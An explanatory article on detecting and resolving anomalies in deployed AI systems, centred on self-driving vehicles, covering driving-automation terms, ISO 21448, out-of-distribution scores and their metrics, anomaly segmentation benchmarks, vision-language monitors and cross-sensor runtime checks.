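# Detecting and fixing anomalies in deployed AI systems, with self-driving vehicles as the main case

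## What is an anomaly in a deployed AI system, and what does resolving it involve?

An anomaly in a deployed AI system is an input, an internal state or a behaviour that departs from what the system's makers designed it to handle or have seen it handle. Examples include a mattress on the motorway in front of a driverless taxi, or a chatbot giving wrong answers the day after an update. Resolving an anomaly begins with a safe immediate response. Someone then has to find out why the event happened and whether it can happen elsewhere, fix the problem, and show that the fix works and has broken nothing else. Self-driving vehicles offer the fullest public record of this process, because recall filings and official investigations document it from the first report of a fault to the repair.

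### The automated driving system

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within set limits. Sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels such as "cyclist" or "red light". Prediction software estimates where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds, planning software picks a path and a speed, and control software converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) groups these stages into four steps (sense, understand, decide, act) and places machine-learning models in the middle two. An error in an early stage affects the later ones.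 If perception labels a rock as a plastic bag, the planner can work flawlessly and still steer over the rock.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016, supplies the industry's vocabulary. It reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task. At Level 3, a person must still take over when the system prompts them. Fallback is the behaviour a system switches to when its normal function can no longer be trusted. A Level 4 system provides its own fallback and does not rely on a human driver to respond, according to Standardland's *Level 4 ADS*. The usual goal of fallback is a minimal risk condition, which Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes as, roughly, where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped when a trip cannot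 or should not continue.

A Level 4 ADS also has approval to drive only within its operational design domain (ODD), a specified set of roads, speeds, weather conditions and times. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of one feature suited to freeway traffic jams and another suited to a single neighbourhood in good weather. It treats the stated level and ODD as a developer's promise to the public. The promise matters for the safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues point out that nobody can assume the guarantees hold outside the ODD. A vehicle can leave its ODD without any signal that it has done so, for example when fog thickens gradually. This is one reason to fit a runtime monitor, a component that checks the system's inputs, outputs or health while it operates.

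### Five kinds of anomaly

Anomalies fall into five broad kinds. The examples are invented.

- An unfamiliar input, unlike the data on which developers trained the model. Engineers call it out-of-distribution (OOD). A carnival float in the shape of a whale turns into the vehicle's lane.
- A familiar object in an unfamiliar role. A tailor's dummy stands at the kerb outside a shop, and the vehicle waits for it to cross.
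- A component fault. The heater in a camera housing fails and ice covers the lens.
- Wrong behaviour on ordinary input. A vehicle stops a metre past the line at junctions where it stopped correctly last week. Since an update introduced this fault into behaviour that used to be correct, it is also a regression.
- An event that hits many vehicles at once. A mobile network fails and forty vehicles lose contact with their remote staff in the same minute.

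These kinds of anomaly overlap. A mass event is distinguished by how many vehicles it affects, so any of the other four kinds can become one. For example, a bad update reaches every vehicle that installs it. A component fault can also look like an unusual scene. Hodge and colleagues list several causes of shifted input data, including blurred cameras, loose sensor mountings, and a software module that assumes Celsius where the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. A monitor that flags unusual input in these cases has detected a real problem, but the cause is a fault in the vehicle rather than anything unusual in the street.

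A vehicle may correctly identify a familiar object in an unfamiliar role and still do the wrong thing. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) used a simulator to drive a car past a billboard that pictured a stop sign and behind a truck carrying a traffic light. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes 112 such scenarios, 42 of them from documented incidents. A vehicle may brake when it should not, as when it brakes at speed for brake lights on a video billboard, or drive on when it should not, as when it takes a charged fire hose for debris and drives over it. Each scenario includes a correct and an incorrect action, so judging whether something has gone wrong requires looking at what the vehicle did, not just at how strange the scene is.

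Researchers also rank unusual scenes by how hard they are to detect. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) lists, from easiest to hardest, dead pixels and overexposure, changes of weather or location, a tree in the middle of the street, and patterns that only a sequence of images reveals. A table in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) includes a "risky scenario", which occurred in the training data but can still end in a collision.

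### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

That last category points to a common confusion. It is tempting to assume that a model fails on unfamiliar inputs and succeeds on familiar ones, in which case a good detector of unfamiliar inputs would be all the protection a system needs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, set out why this is wrong. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to an input $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ the true answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

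$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

The in-distribution domain is a different set, made up of all inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data. The two sets overlap a good deal, but in practice they are never the same. The model gets some unfamiliar inputs right because it generalises, and it gets some inputs wrong even though they look just like the training data.

Models can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones, and both happen often enough to matter. Guérin and colleagues took an image classifier with 93.7% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs and brightened the pictures in steps. Accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. At the mildest step, a monitor that rejected every brightened picture would have discarded mostly correct answers. The same classifier also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. The team then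 simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that always distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Even in the most favourable tests, where the unfamiliar pictures showed classes the model had never learned, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors. These are small-image classifiers from several years ago, so the percentages will not carry over to a vehicle, but unfamiliar inputs and model errors will still be different sets.

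Hodge and colleagues illustrate this gap with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's ODD. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but too few training images show it. A third sign appears in the training data, but the model has failed to learn it because of how its developers tuned the training. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats in nearly the same way, into ODD violations, OOD threats and in-distribution errors. Developers can address the first kind of problem by keeping the vehicle out of places outside its ODD, the second by collecting more data, and the third by changing the model.

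Model scope also explains why regressions are hard to catch with a monitor that compares inputs with training data. Each model has its own scope, so an update changes the scope even if the roads and the training data stay the same. A regression is an input that was inside the old model's scope but is outside the new one's. That input may be completely ordinary, in which case the monitor won't flag it.

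### ISO 21448 and the four scenario areas

ISO 26262, a long-standing automotive standard, covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including software, on the assumption that the intended function is safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. It attributes these hazards to functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification or performance that is inadequate for the situation. An insufficiency can lie dormant for years until a specific circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, leads to hazardous behaviour. One example in the draft standard (ISO, 2021) is a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps.

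ISO 21448 covers most problems with machine learning. Its scope statement also includes remote assistance when it can lead to a safety hazard, but the standard does not cover cyberattacks. The boundary between ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 is not entirely clear, and ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered a type of systematic fault.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by two questions: does anyone know about the scenario, and does it lead to hazardous behaviour?

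| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A stop sign at a junction, which the vehicle obeys | Area 2: low sun behind a traffic light, already on the engineers' test list |
| Unknown | An odd scene that nobody foresaw and the vehicle handles correctly | Area 3: an odd scene that nobody foresaw and the vehicle handles badly |

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the aim as enlarging the safe areas and shrinking the unsafe ones. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that engineers must evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly, whereas for unknown ones they can only show by statistical testing that the risk is low enough. Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a repair moves it out of the hazardous column. A regression makes a known safe scenario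 hazardous again while everyone still counts it as safe.

The standard offers no way to measure the size of area 3. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found 16 suggested methods for judging the remaining risk but no metric for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that the approach assumes developers can write sufficiently complete specifications before deployment. The objection is fair, although the 2022 edition added a clause on the operation phase. UN News (2026) reports that new UN rules also address operation by requiring audited safety management over the whole life of an ADS, with continuous monitoring and reporting of its performance.

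### Three time scales

In the first seconds of an anomaly, the ADS has to brake or steer without remote help. At 50 km/h the vehicle travels about 14 metres every second, so it would go too far before staff in a distant office could respond.

Remote assistance takes seconds to minutes. A person elsewhere looks at the camera images and advises the ADS, which may accept or reject the advice; the person does not drive. People supply context that software lacks, but they also make mistakes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes a case in which a remote agent answered incorrectly when asked whether a school bus had its signals on.

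The organisation responds over hours to months. Its engineers learn of the case through field monitoring, the collection and review of events from systems in service. They start with containment, a quick restriction that reduces exposure to the fault before they repair its cause. Containment reduces uptime, the share of promised service time in which the system delivers the service, so a restriction can be too broad as well as too late. They may release the repair as a hotfix, an urgent software change outside the normal schedule, or in the next planned release. A staged rollout sends it to a growing share of the fleet, with checks at each stage. If the fault is a safety defect, US law requires a recall, which consists of a formal notice and a remedy. The remedy may be a software update that doesn't require returning the vehicle.

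A hypothetical example shows how the three are related. Overnight, high wind tears a stop sign off its post and leaves it face up in a city street, well away from any junction. A driverless taxi approaches at 45 km/h. Its camera software identifies a stop sign, its lidar detects a flat object a few centimetres high, and its map shows no stop sign nearby. A runtime monitor detects the conflict, and the ADS stops the taxi nine metres short of the sign, four seconds after the first detection. The planner's rule for a stop sign is to stop and then proceed, but here that would mean driving over sheet metal with a bolt in it.

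The ADS therefore sends its images to remote assistance with a prompt to classify the object as a traffic sign or an obstacle. A remote worker picks "obstacle" and suggests passing on the left. The ADS rejects the suggestion while a van is coming the other way, accepts it once the lane is clear, and moves off 50 seconds after it stopped.

Within the hour, the operations team closes the block to the fleet and calls the city, which clears the road by eight. This ends the incident but doesn't fix the fault, so engineers search the fleet's logs for stop signs that aren't on the map. They find eleven similar scenes. In nine, the vehicle asked for help. In the other two, it stopped, treated the sign as obeyed, and drove over it, so the safety team has to decide whether there is a defect that requires a recall. That same week, a hotfix goes out to make vehicles stay stopped and ask for help when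 a stop sign is lying flat.

The anomaly has two causes. The training images contain almost no signs lying down, and the planner's specification applies its rule to anything labelled "stop sign", whatever the sign's position. Engineers add images and rewrite the rule. Their first version passes all eleven logged scenes but fails on ordinary roadworks, where it ignores the stop sign in a worker's hand because the map does not show it. This regression delays them by another two weeks.

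The second version passes both sets of tests and reaches the whole fleet in stages over five weeks. In the following three months, vehicles meet seven fallen signs and treat every one as an obstacle. Seven successes are weak evidence, since a fix that failed one time in three would still succeed seven times in a row about 6% of the time. The team therefore stages forty more fallen signs on a test track, in different light and at different angles. It also compares how often vehicles on the old and new software miss upright and hand-held stop signs. The new software handles all forty fallen signs correctly and misses no more real signs than the old. The engineers wait for these results before withdrawing the hotfix rule and adding the fallen sign to the tests that every later release must pass.

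## How can a system tell that an input is unlike its training data?

A neural network produces an answer for any input of the right size, whether or not a sensible answer exists. A classifier that knows only cars, cyclists and pedestrians will label a loose horse as one of the three, sometimes with high confidence. To detect such inputs, engineers have the system compute a second number from each input, called the out-of-distribution (OOD) score, and choose a threshold for it. The system treats an input as unfamiliar if its score crosses the threshold.

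The number can come from the model's output, its internal layers or the raw image. Hodge and colleagues, who survey OOD detection across the whole development of safety-critical systems, distinguish filters, which are part of the model, from wrappers, which run as a second algorithm around it. A filter is efficient, but its quality depends on the model it is supposed to check. A wrapper is more independent but usually needs more computation. Developers can also use many of these methods before release to look for gaps in their training data.

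### Five ways to compute a score

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. For each class $c$ the network outputs a raw number $z_c$, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class, and a low value counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Suppose a network with three classes outputs the logits (2.0, 1.0, 0.1). Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1.105, which add up to 11.212, so the top probability is 7.389 / 11.212, or about 0.66.

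The energy score uses the same logits but skips the division:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. In the example, the energy is $-\log 11.21 = -2.42$. Adding 8 to every logit multiplies each exponential by the same factor, which cancels out in the softmax, so the top probability is still 0.66. But the energy drops to -10.42, which suggests a much more familiar input. The two scores are related by $\log p_{\max} = z_{\max} + E(x)$. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, while energy also depends on their overall level, which tends to be higher when the image contains patterns the network has learned.

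Two other scores use the network's internal features. Just before its final layer, a classifier has condensed the image into a long list of numbers, the feature vector $e(x)$, and images that look alike to the network have vectors that lie close together. For the Mahalanobis score, engineers run the training images through the network and compute the mean vector $\mu_c$ of each class, along with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features normally vary. A new input's score is its squared distance from the nearest class mean, in units of that normal variation:

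$$M(x) = \min_c \,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

For example, suppose a class has its mean at zero and two independent features, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input at (10, 0) scores 100/100 = 1. An input at (0, 5) scores 25, although it is closer to the mean by ordinary distance, because the second feature rarely varies that much.

This works well if each class forms a single oval cloud. If buses form two clouds, one for day and one for night, their mean lies in the empty space between them, and a strange input that lands there gets a low score. The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about shape. It is the distance to the $k$-th closest training example $x_{(k)}$:

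$$D_k(x) = \lVert e(x) - e(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

With $k = 5$, an input counts as familiar only if at least five training examples lie nearby. But the vehicle has to store a large set of feature vectors and search it for every frame.

Reconstruction error needs no classifier at all. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. Developers train it on normal images only, in the hope that it will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt image and $n$ the number of pixel values, the score is

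$$R(x) = \frac{1}{n}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Hodge and colleagues note that an autoencoder's reconstruction error is a less accurate signal for inputs near the edge of the training distribution, and that combining it with a Mahalanobis distance helps. The method can also miss simple images such as thick fog, which contains so little detail that an autoencoder may rebuild it almost perfectly without having trained on it.

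None of the five is best everywhere. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of several output-based scores in which no method won on every dataset and model, although plain softmax did best overall. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested detection methods on 56 image classifiers and found that the pairing of model and method accounted for over 20% of the variation in performance. Beyond a basic level, training a classifier to be more accurate sometimes made detection worse. An update that improves a vehicle's perception could therefore weaken an unchanged detector, so the detector needs retesting with every new model.

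### What a 5% false-alarm rate means on the road

Researchers usually report two figures for a detector. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of normal inputs flagged at every possible threshold. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) defines it more intuitively as the probability that an OOD input gets a higher score than a normal one. Suppose three normal frames score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two OOD frames score 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD frame scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with the 0.5 expected from random scores.

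The second figure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. Engineers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, then measure what share of normal inputs it also flags. Some papers instead use the name for the share of OOD inputs the detector misses when it accepts 95% of normal inputs, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

At an FPR95 of 5%, a detector that checks 10 camera frames a second would raise a false alarm about every two seconds, which is too often for a taxi to stop each time. One remedy is to wait for five flagged frames in a row. If frames were independent, the chance of five consecutive false flags would be $0.05^5$, or about 3 in 10 million, which is roughly one false alarm every 90 hours. However, the chance of catching a real anomaly in a given set of five frames would also fall, to $0.95^5$, or 77%. The fifth frame also arrives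 0.4 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres in that time.

Frames are not independent, though. Whatever causes an error, such as glare or an oddly painted van, usually stays in view for a while. If false flags came in runs of 20 frames, a 5% rate would mean a run every 40 seconds, and the five-frame rule would remove none of them. Misses cluster in the same way, so if the detector misses an object in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Measuring how often a given rule would raise an alarm requires long recordings of ordinary driving.

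False flags are a bigger problem when anomalies are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 shows something unfamiliar. In a million frames, or about 28 hours of driving, the detector catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar frames and flags about 50,000 ordinary ones, which is more than 500 false flags for each correct one. AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how common anomalies are. Hodge and colleagues recommend that a safety requirement specify a false-positive rate at a stated detection rate, because no one can test a requirement for "a robust OOD detector". They also warn that a good figure does not prove safety, since a detector that is right 99% of the time can still leave serious hazards.

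### Finding unknown objects in the image

Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel its own score, so the planner can locate a strange object, which it can't do from a single score for the whole frame. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates how common each part of the image would be in normal traffic scenes. Two large pretrained vision networks turn small regions of the image into feature vectors. Normalising flows, which are models that learn a probability density, then estimate how likely each vector is under the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes. The method gives high anomaly scores to regions whose vectors are unlikely.

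These raw scores are patchy, so the method uses SAM3, a general-purpose segmentation model, to outline the objects in the image, and averages the scores within each outline. SAM3 also finds everything that matches the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and the method gives those areas the lowest score in the image. This stops a drawing on the tarmac from raising an alarm, but it could also hide a real hazard if SAM3 mistakes something flat for part of the road. On one test set of small lost objects, the two steps together raised average precision (a measure of how many flagged pixels are truly anomalous) from 60.4 to 81.3, but also raised FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%.

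The best methods make few errors on the older public benchmarks but many more on the newer ISSU benchmark. SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC), one of the older benchmarks, has one track for small obstacles on the road and another for larger anomalies anywhere in the scene. On the obstacle track, SAFe has an FPR95 of 0.04%, and several other methods are at 0.1%. The table shows FPR95, in per cent of pixels, for SAFe and four earlier methods on larger anomalies.

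| Method | SMIYC | ISSU static, trained on ISSU | ISSU temporal, trained on ISSU | ISSU static, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 2.0 | 3.0 | 89.7 | 92.9 |
| EAM | 4.1 | 4.2 | 91.4 | 95.4 |
| RbA | 4.6 | 3.9 | 29.4 | 80.7 |
| PixOOD | 54.3 | 39.4 | 56.5 | 73.7 |
| SAFe | 4.1 | 17.7 | 19.0 | 16.9 |

UNO's FPR95 rises from 2.0% to 92.9%, meaning it has to flag nearly the whole image to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels. This is partly because FPR95 depends on the hardest anomalies. In the last column's setting, UNO has better average precision than SAFe, 55.5 against 32.1, so it ranks many anomalies well but scores the hardest ones below almost everything else. SAFe is steadier, but even its FPR95 of 17% would be far too high for a vehicle. An operator can't predict from a method's SMIYC result alone how it will do in a new city.

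Even a pixel error rate of 0.04% can produce a false object. In an image of 1024 by 2048 pixels, that is about 840 pixels, enough to form a square 29 pixels wide if they lie together. Finding whole objects is also harder than finding pixels. SAFe's average precision is 41.7 when the task is to outline each road obstacle separately, compared with 95.5 for pixels on the SMIYC obstacle track. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres. The SAM3 step accounts for three-quarters of the processing time.

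Some newer methods also use models that connect images with text. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a gain of 6.4 points in precision over an older method on SMIYC's larger anomalies. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 75.0 on a set of lost objects after adding text prompts for out-of-distribution objects. These prompts are most useful for hazards that people anticipated when writing them.

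### Do the scores measure the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better formulas will not fix these problems. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. Softmax and energy scores reflect how clearly the network favours one label, and the Mahalanobis score reflects how unusual the input's features are. An input from a completely different source can still produce a clear label and ordinary features.

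Researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it with dogs. The network had not needed to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so the dogs' feature vectors overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. With larger networks, they also trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that learned from the features of both normal and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. A real detector never has that advantage, yet the oracle still made errors on the harder datasets. Those errors come from the features themselves, so no score computed from the features can avoid them. Even the largest network they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, had more than 5% of this kind of error.

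It is just as common for a system to mistake a familiar input for an unfamiliar one. Many ordinary photographs contain several objects, so more than one label fits and the network is rightly uncertain. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with unfamiliar ones, uncertainty scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. A popular remedy is to train the network to be uncertain on a collection of strange images. This made it better at most detection tests but cut its accuracy by over 10% on images with changes such as noise, which is a serious drawback for a car that has to drive in rain.

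An alternative is to model the density of normal inputs, $p_{\text{id}}(x)$, and flag anything improbable. This is not quite right either. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best possible score is a ratio,

$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)},$$

because the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, guarantees that no other score catches more OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example in which normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of the ratio is then $2x - 2$. Inputs at 3 and at -3 are equally improbable under the normal curve, so a density score flags both or neither. But the input at 3 is 55 times as likely to occur under the OOD curve as under the normal one, while the input at -3 is about 3,000 times less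 likely. To compute the ratio, developers would have to know the distribution of things the vehicle has yet to meet.

Even a perfect ratio has no term for loss, which measures the consequences of a mistake. Paplhám and colleagues show that to minimise its errors, a system should decline to answer where its expected loss is highest. An inflatable snowman in a front garden may be highly unfamiliar but make no difference to the drive. Hodge and colleagues similarly complain that safety researchers sometimes treat "out-of-distribution" and "unsafe" as synonyms. When Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty, some ranked first on one task and last on another.

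One of several replies is that some bad results come from flawed tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that a widely used benchmark had included a class from the training data among its supposedly unfamiliar images. Correcting this raised one AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, and it does not address the experiment with the dogs.

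A more useful approach is to use each score for the task it does well. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, compared scores on recordings of brain activity that a classifier labels as normal or abnormal. They created unfamiliar recordings by, for example, changing the sampling rate or swapping electrodes. Softmax and energy scores were mostly close to chance at detecting these changes. A method using a generative model, which learns what unaltered recordings look like without any labels, reached an AUROC above 0.9 in most conditions. But among unaltered recordings, softmax was much better than the generative method at predicting which ones the classifier would get wrong.

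The classifier was right 80.5% of the time on normal recordings and 67.5% of the time on an equal mix of normal and resampled ones. Refusing to answer when softmax confidence was low raised accuracy on the mix only to 69.3%. Refusing unfamiliar recordings raised it to 80.7%, and applying both rules raised it to 84.1%. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) likewise proposes two scores with two thresholds, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for likely errors.

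Bomatter and Gouk's experiment also qualifies the case against density models. Raw probability failed badly on some changes to the recordings. When they filtered out the fast components of the signal, raw probability had an AUROC of 0.016, so it almost always rated the altered recording as more normal than the original. A corrected score from the same model, which flags recordings as unusual if they are too improbable or too probable, reached 0.975. Generative models can therefore work well if developers choose the right statistic, though nobody has shown that the same statistic would work for street scenes.

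The objection is correct that a high softmax or energy score doesn't establish that an input is unfamiliar. These scores are still useful as warnings of error, and Dario and colleagues suggest classifying them that way and judging them by whether the model's answer was correct. However, the medical result only partly applies to driving. With both rules in force, the medical system answered only 44% of the mixed recordings and could leave the rest to a doctor. A moving car cannot skip half of what its cameras show, so its software must identify which uncertainties affect the next manoeuvre.

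### Familiar objects in odd roles

A stop sign printed on a billboard can go undetected by every score above because it looks like the stop signs in the training data. Spotting the problem takes some knowledge of what billboards are. In 2023, Elhafsi and colleagues drove a simulated car past such a billboard and tried to get that knowledge from a large language model by having it reason over a description of the scene. Sinha and colleagues introduced a system called AESOP in 2024. As Hodge and colleagues describe it, AESOP first compares the current situation with earlier experience and then uses a language model to choose a fallback. The comparison is quick, and the slow language model has to run only on scenes that seem unusual.

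Later systems use vision-language models, which take images directly. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested several models on real edge cases and found them potentially useful as an addition to the driving system, but its results are qualitative. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) reports that simply prompting a model for anomalies is unreliable. Its method has the model describe the street, infrastructure, movable objects and surroundings separately before judging the whole scene. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds explicit rules, for example that no unexpected object should be in the drivable area and that the traffic lights should make sense for the junction.

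Adejumo and colleagues' monitor judges the vehicle's action as well as the scene. It gives a vision-language model a 2.5-second video clip that ends before the outcome, and the model predicts whether a good driver would continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the vehicle did. If the model predicts that a good driver would continue past a billboard and the vehicle brakes to a halt, the monitor flags an anomaly. "Continue" and "slow" count as compatible, so the monitor cannot catch a vehicle that slows down for no reason.

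The test used 235 short computer-generated clips, 110 of which showed the wrong action. The monitor was right on 83.0% of the clips, compared with 74.5% for the same model judging each video in a single step. It caught 85 of the 110 wrong actions, up from 59, but it also raised false alarms on 15 of the 125 correct ones, up from 9. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 12% on scenes chosen because they were unusual, and the rate in ordinary traffic is unknown.

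The average combines two kinds of failure that the monitor caught at very different rates. In a variant of the test where people marked the moment of decision in each clip, the monitor caught 65 of 70 cases in which the vehicle reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which it ignored a real hazard, which is usually the more dangerous failure. When the prediction was right, the comparison step was correct in 180 of 181 cases, so the difficulty is in working out what an unusual scene requires. Half of the variant's 42 errors came from a single family of scenes with murals, on which the simpler one-step method did better.

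Adejumo and colleagues also show that a test like this can easily overstate a model's accuracy. After further training, their model was 93.6% accurate on new versions of scenes it had already seen, but at most 73.6% accurate on families of scenes it had not seen, which was worse than with no extra training. The main result has a similar weakness, because they chose part of the prompt by trying more than 30 wordings on the same 235 clips.

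The monitor is too slow to use in traffic for now. The variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 650 metres in that time. The monitor also requires data on what the vehicle has already done, so it is best suited to reviewing recorded drives. The same comparison could in principle work on the planner's intended path before the vehicle follows it, but Adejumo and colleagues have not tested that.

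## How does a vehicle catch its own errors, and what does it do next?

A detector of unfamiliar inputs does not catch the error when a vehicle misjudges a scene that looks ordinary. Other runtime monitors check for contradictions: two sensors that disagree, an object that moves in a way the software did not predict, or a plan that breaks a traffic rule. The vehicle can rarely tell from a contradiction which side is wrong, so it has to choose a safe response before anyone knows the cause.

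### Checks that look for contradictions

Cameras and lidar fail in different ways. A camera model can mistake a picture of a car for a car, while lidar picks up only a flat surface. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses this difference and tested it in a German car park. They put a box with a poster of a car on it in the path of a Volkswagen ID.3. The camera model labelled the poster a truck, the lidar model found a few scattered points and gave them no vehicle label, and the mismatch triggered an emergency stop.

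Readings from two sensors with different ranges and fields of view will always differ somewhat, so the monitor compares objects only inside a "Safe Zone" around the car. It recalculates the zone from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. The monitor treats the two models as consistent if the class, distance and dimensions they give for an object differ by less than tolerances derived from a hazard analysis.

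The design requires a majority of independent models to confirm each object. The test car had only two models, so it could detect a disagreement but not resolve it by majority vote. A third model would help if the models' errors were independent. If each missed 1% of objects, at least two of the three would miss the same object only 0.03% of the time. But if half of each model's misses had a cause shared by all three, such as heavy snow or a gap in the training data they had in common, the majority would miss at least 0.5% of objects, about 17 times as many.

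A vehicle can also catch errors by tracking objects over time. Real objects do not vanish or turn from a lorry into a bicycle, and Dario and colleagues describe monitors that flag such disappearances and label changes, along with objects of implausible size. A related check applies the Mahalanobis distance to positions instead of image features. It measures how far an object is from its predicted position, in units of the usual prediction error. Suppose the software predicts that an object will stay put, but half a second later the object has moved 0.7 metres further into the road, which is walking pace. If the usual error is 0.2 metres, the difference is 3.5 standard deviations, which would occur by chance about once in 2,000 measurements. The object is almost certainly moving, whatever label the software has given it.

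Rule checks compare the planned path with traffic law, for example by rejecting any path that crosses a solid line or enters a junction on red. They depend on perception, since a rule about red lights does nothing if the camera software has missed the light. ODD checks compare measured conditions, such as position, time of day and rainfall, with the approved ones. Health checks cover the hardware, such as whether each sensor still sends data on time, the brake pressure matches the command, or a computer is overheating. Most ODD monitors apply fixed rules to ordinary measurements, so engineers can verify and certify them, as Dario and colleagues point out. The same is true of most health checks, but monitors that have to interpret images are much harder to verify and certify.

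### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues also measured how much each monitor adds to the others, using software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The detector drew a box around the runway, and the box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. By that strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

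Three monitors ran in sequence. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approved approach, which allows at most 3 nautical miles of distance and 10 degrees of roll. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixels are) and rejected images with extreme values. The out-of-model-scope monitor rejected an image if the detector's internal values just before its output fell outside the ranges that correct detections had produced in training.

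The table gives the results as percentages of all test images.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, more than twice as many as the best single monitor, so they were catching largely different errors. They also rejected about 39% of the detector's correct answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the detector unavailable too often for use in safety-critical systems. However, the experiment treats each image separately, while an aircraft takes many images on one approach. One rejected image matters little if the next one passes, but it matters a great deal if the cause is fog that lasts all the way down.

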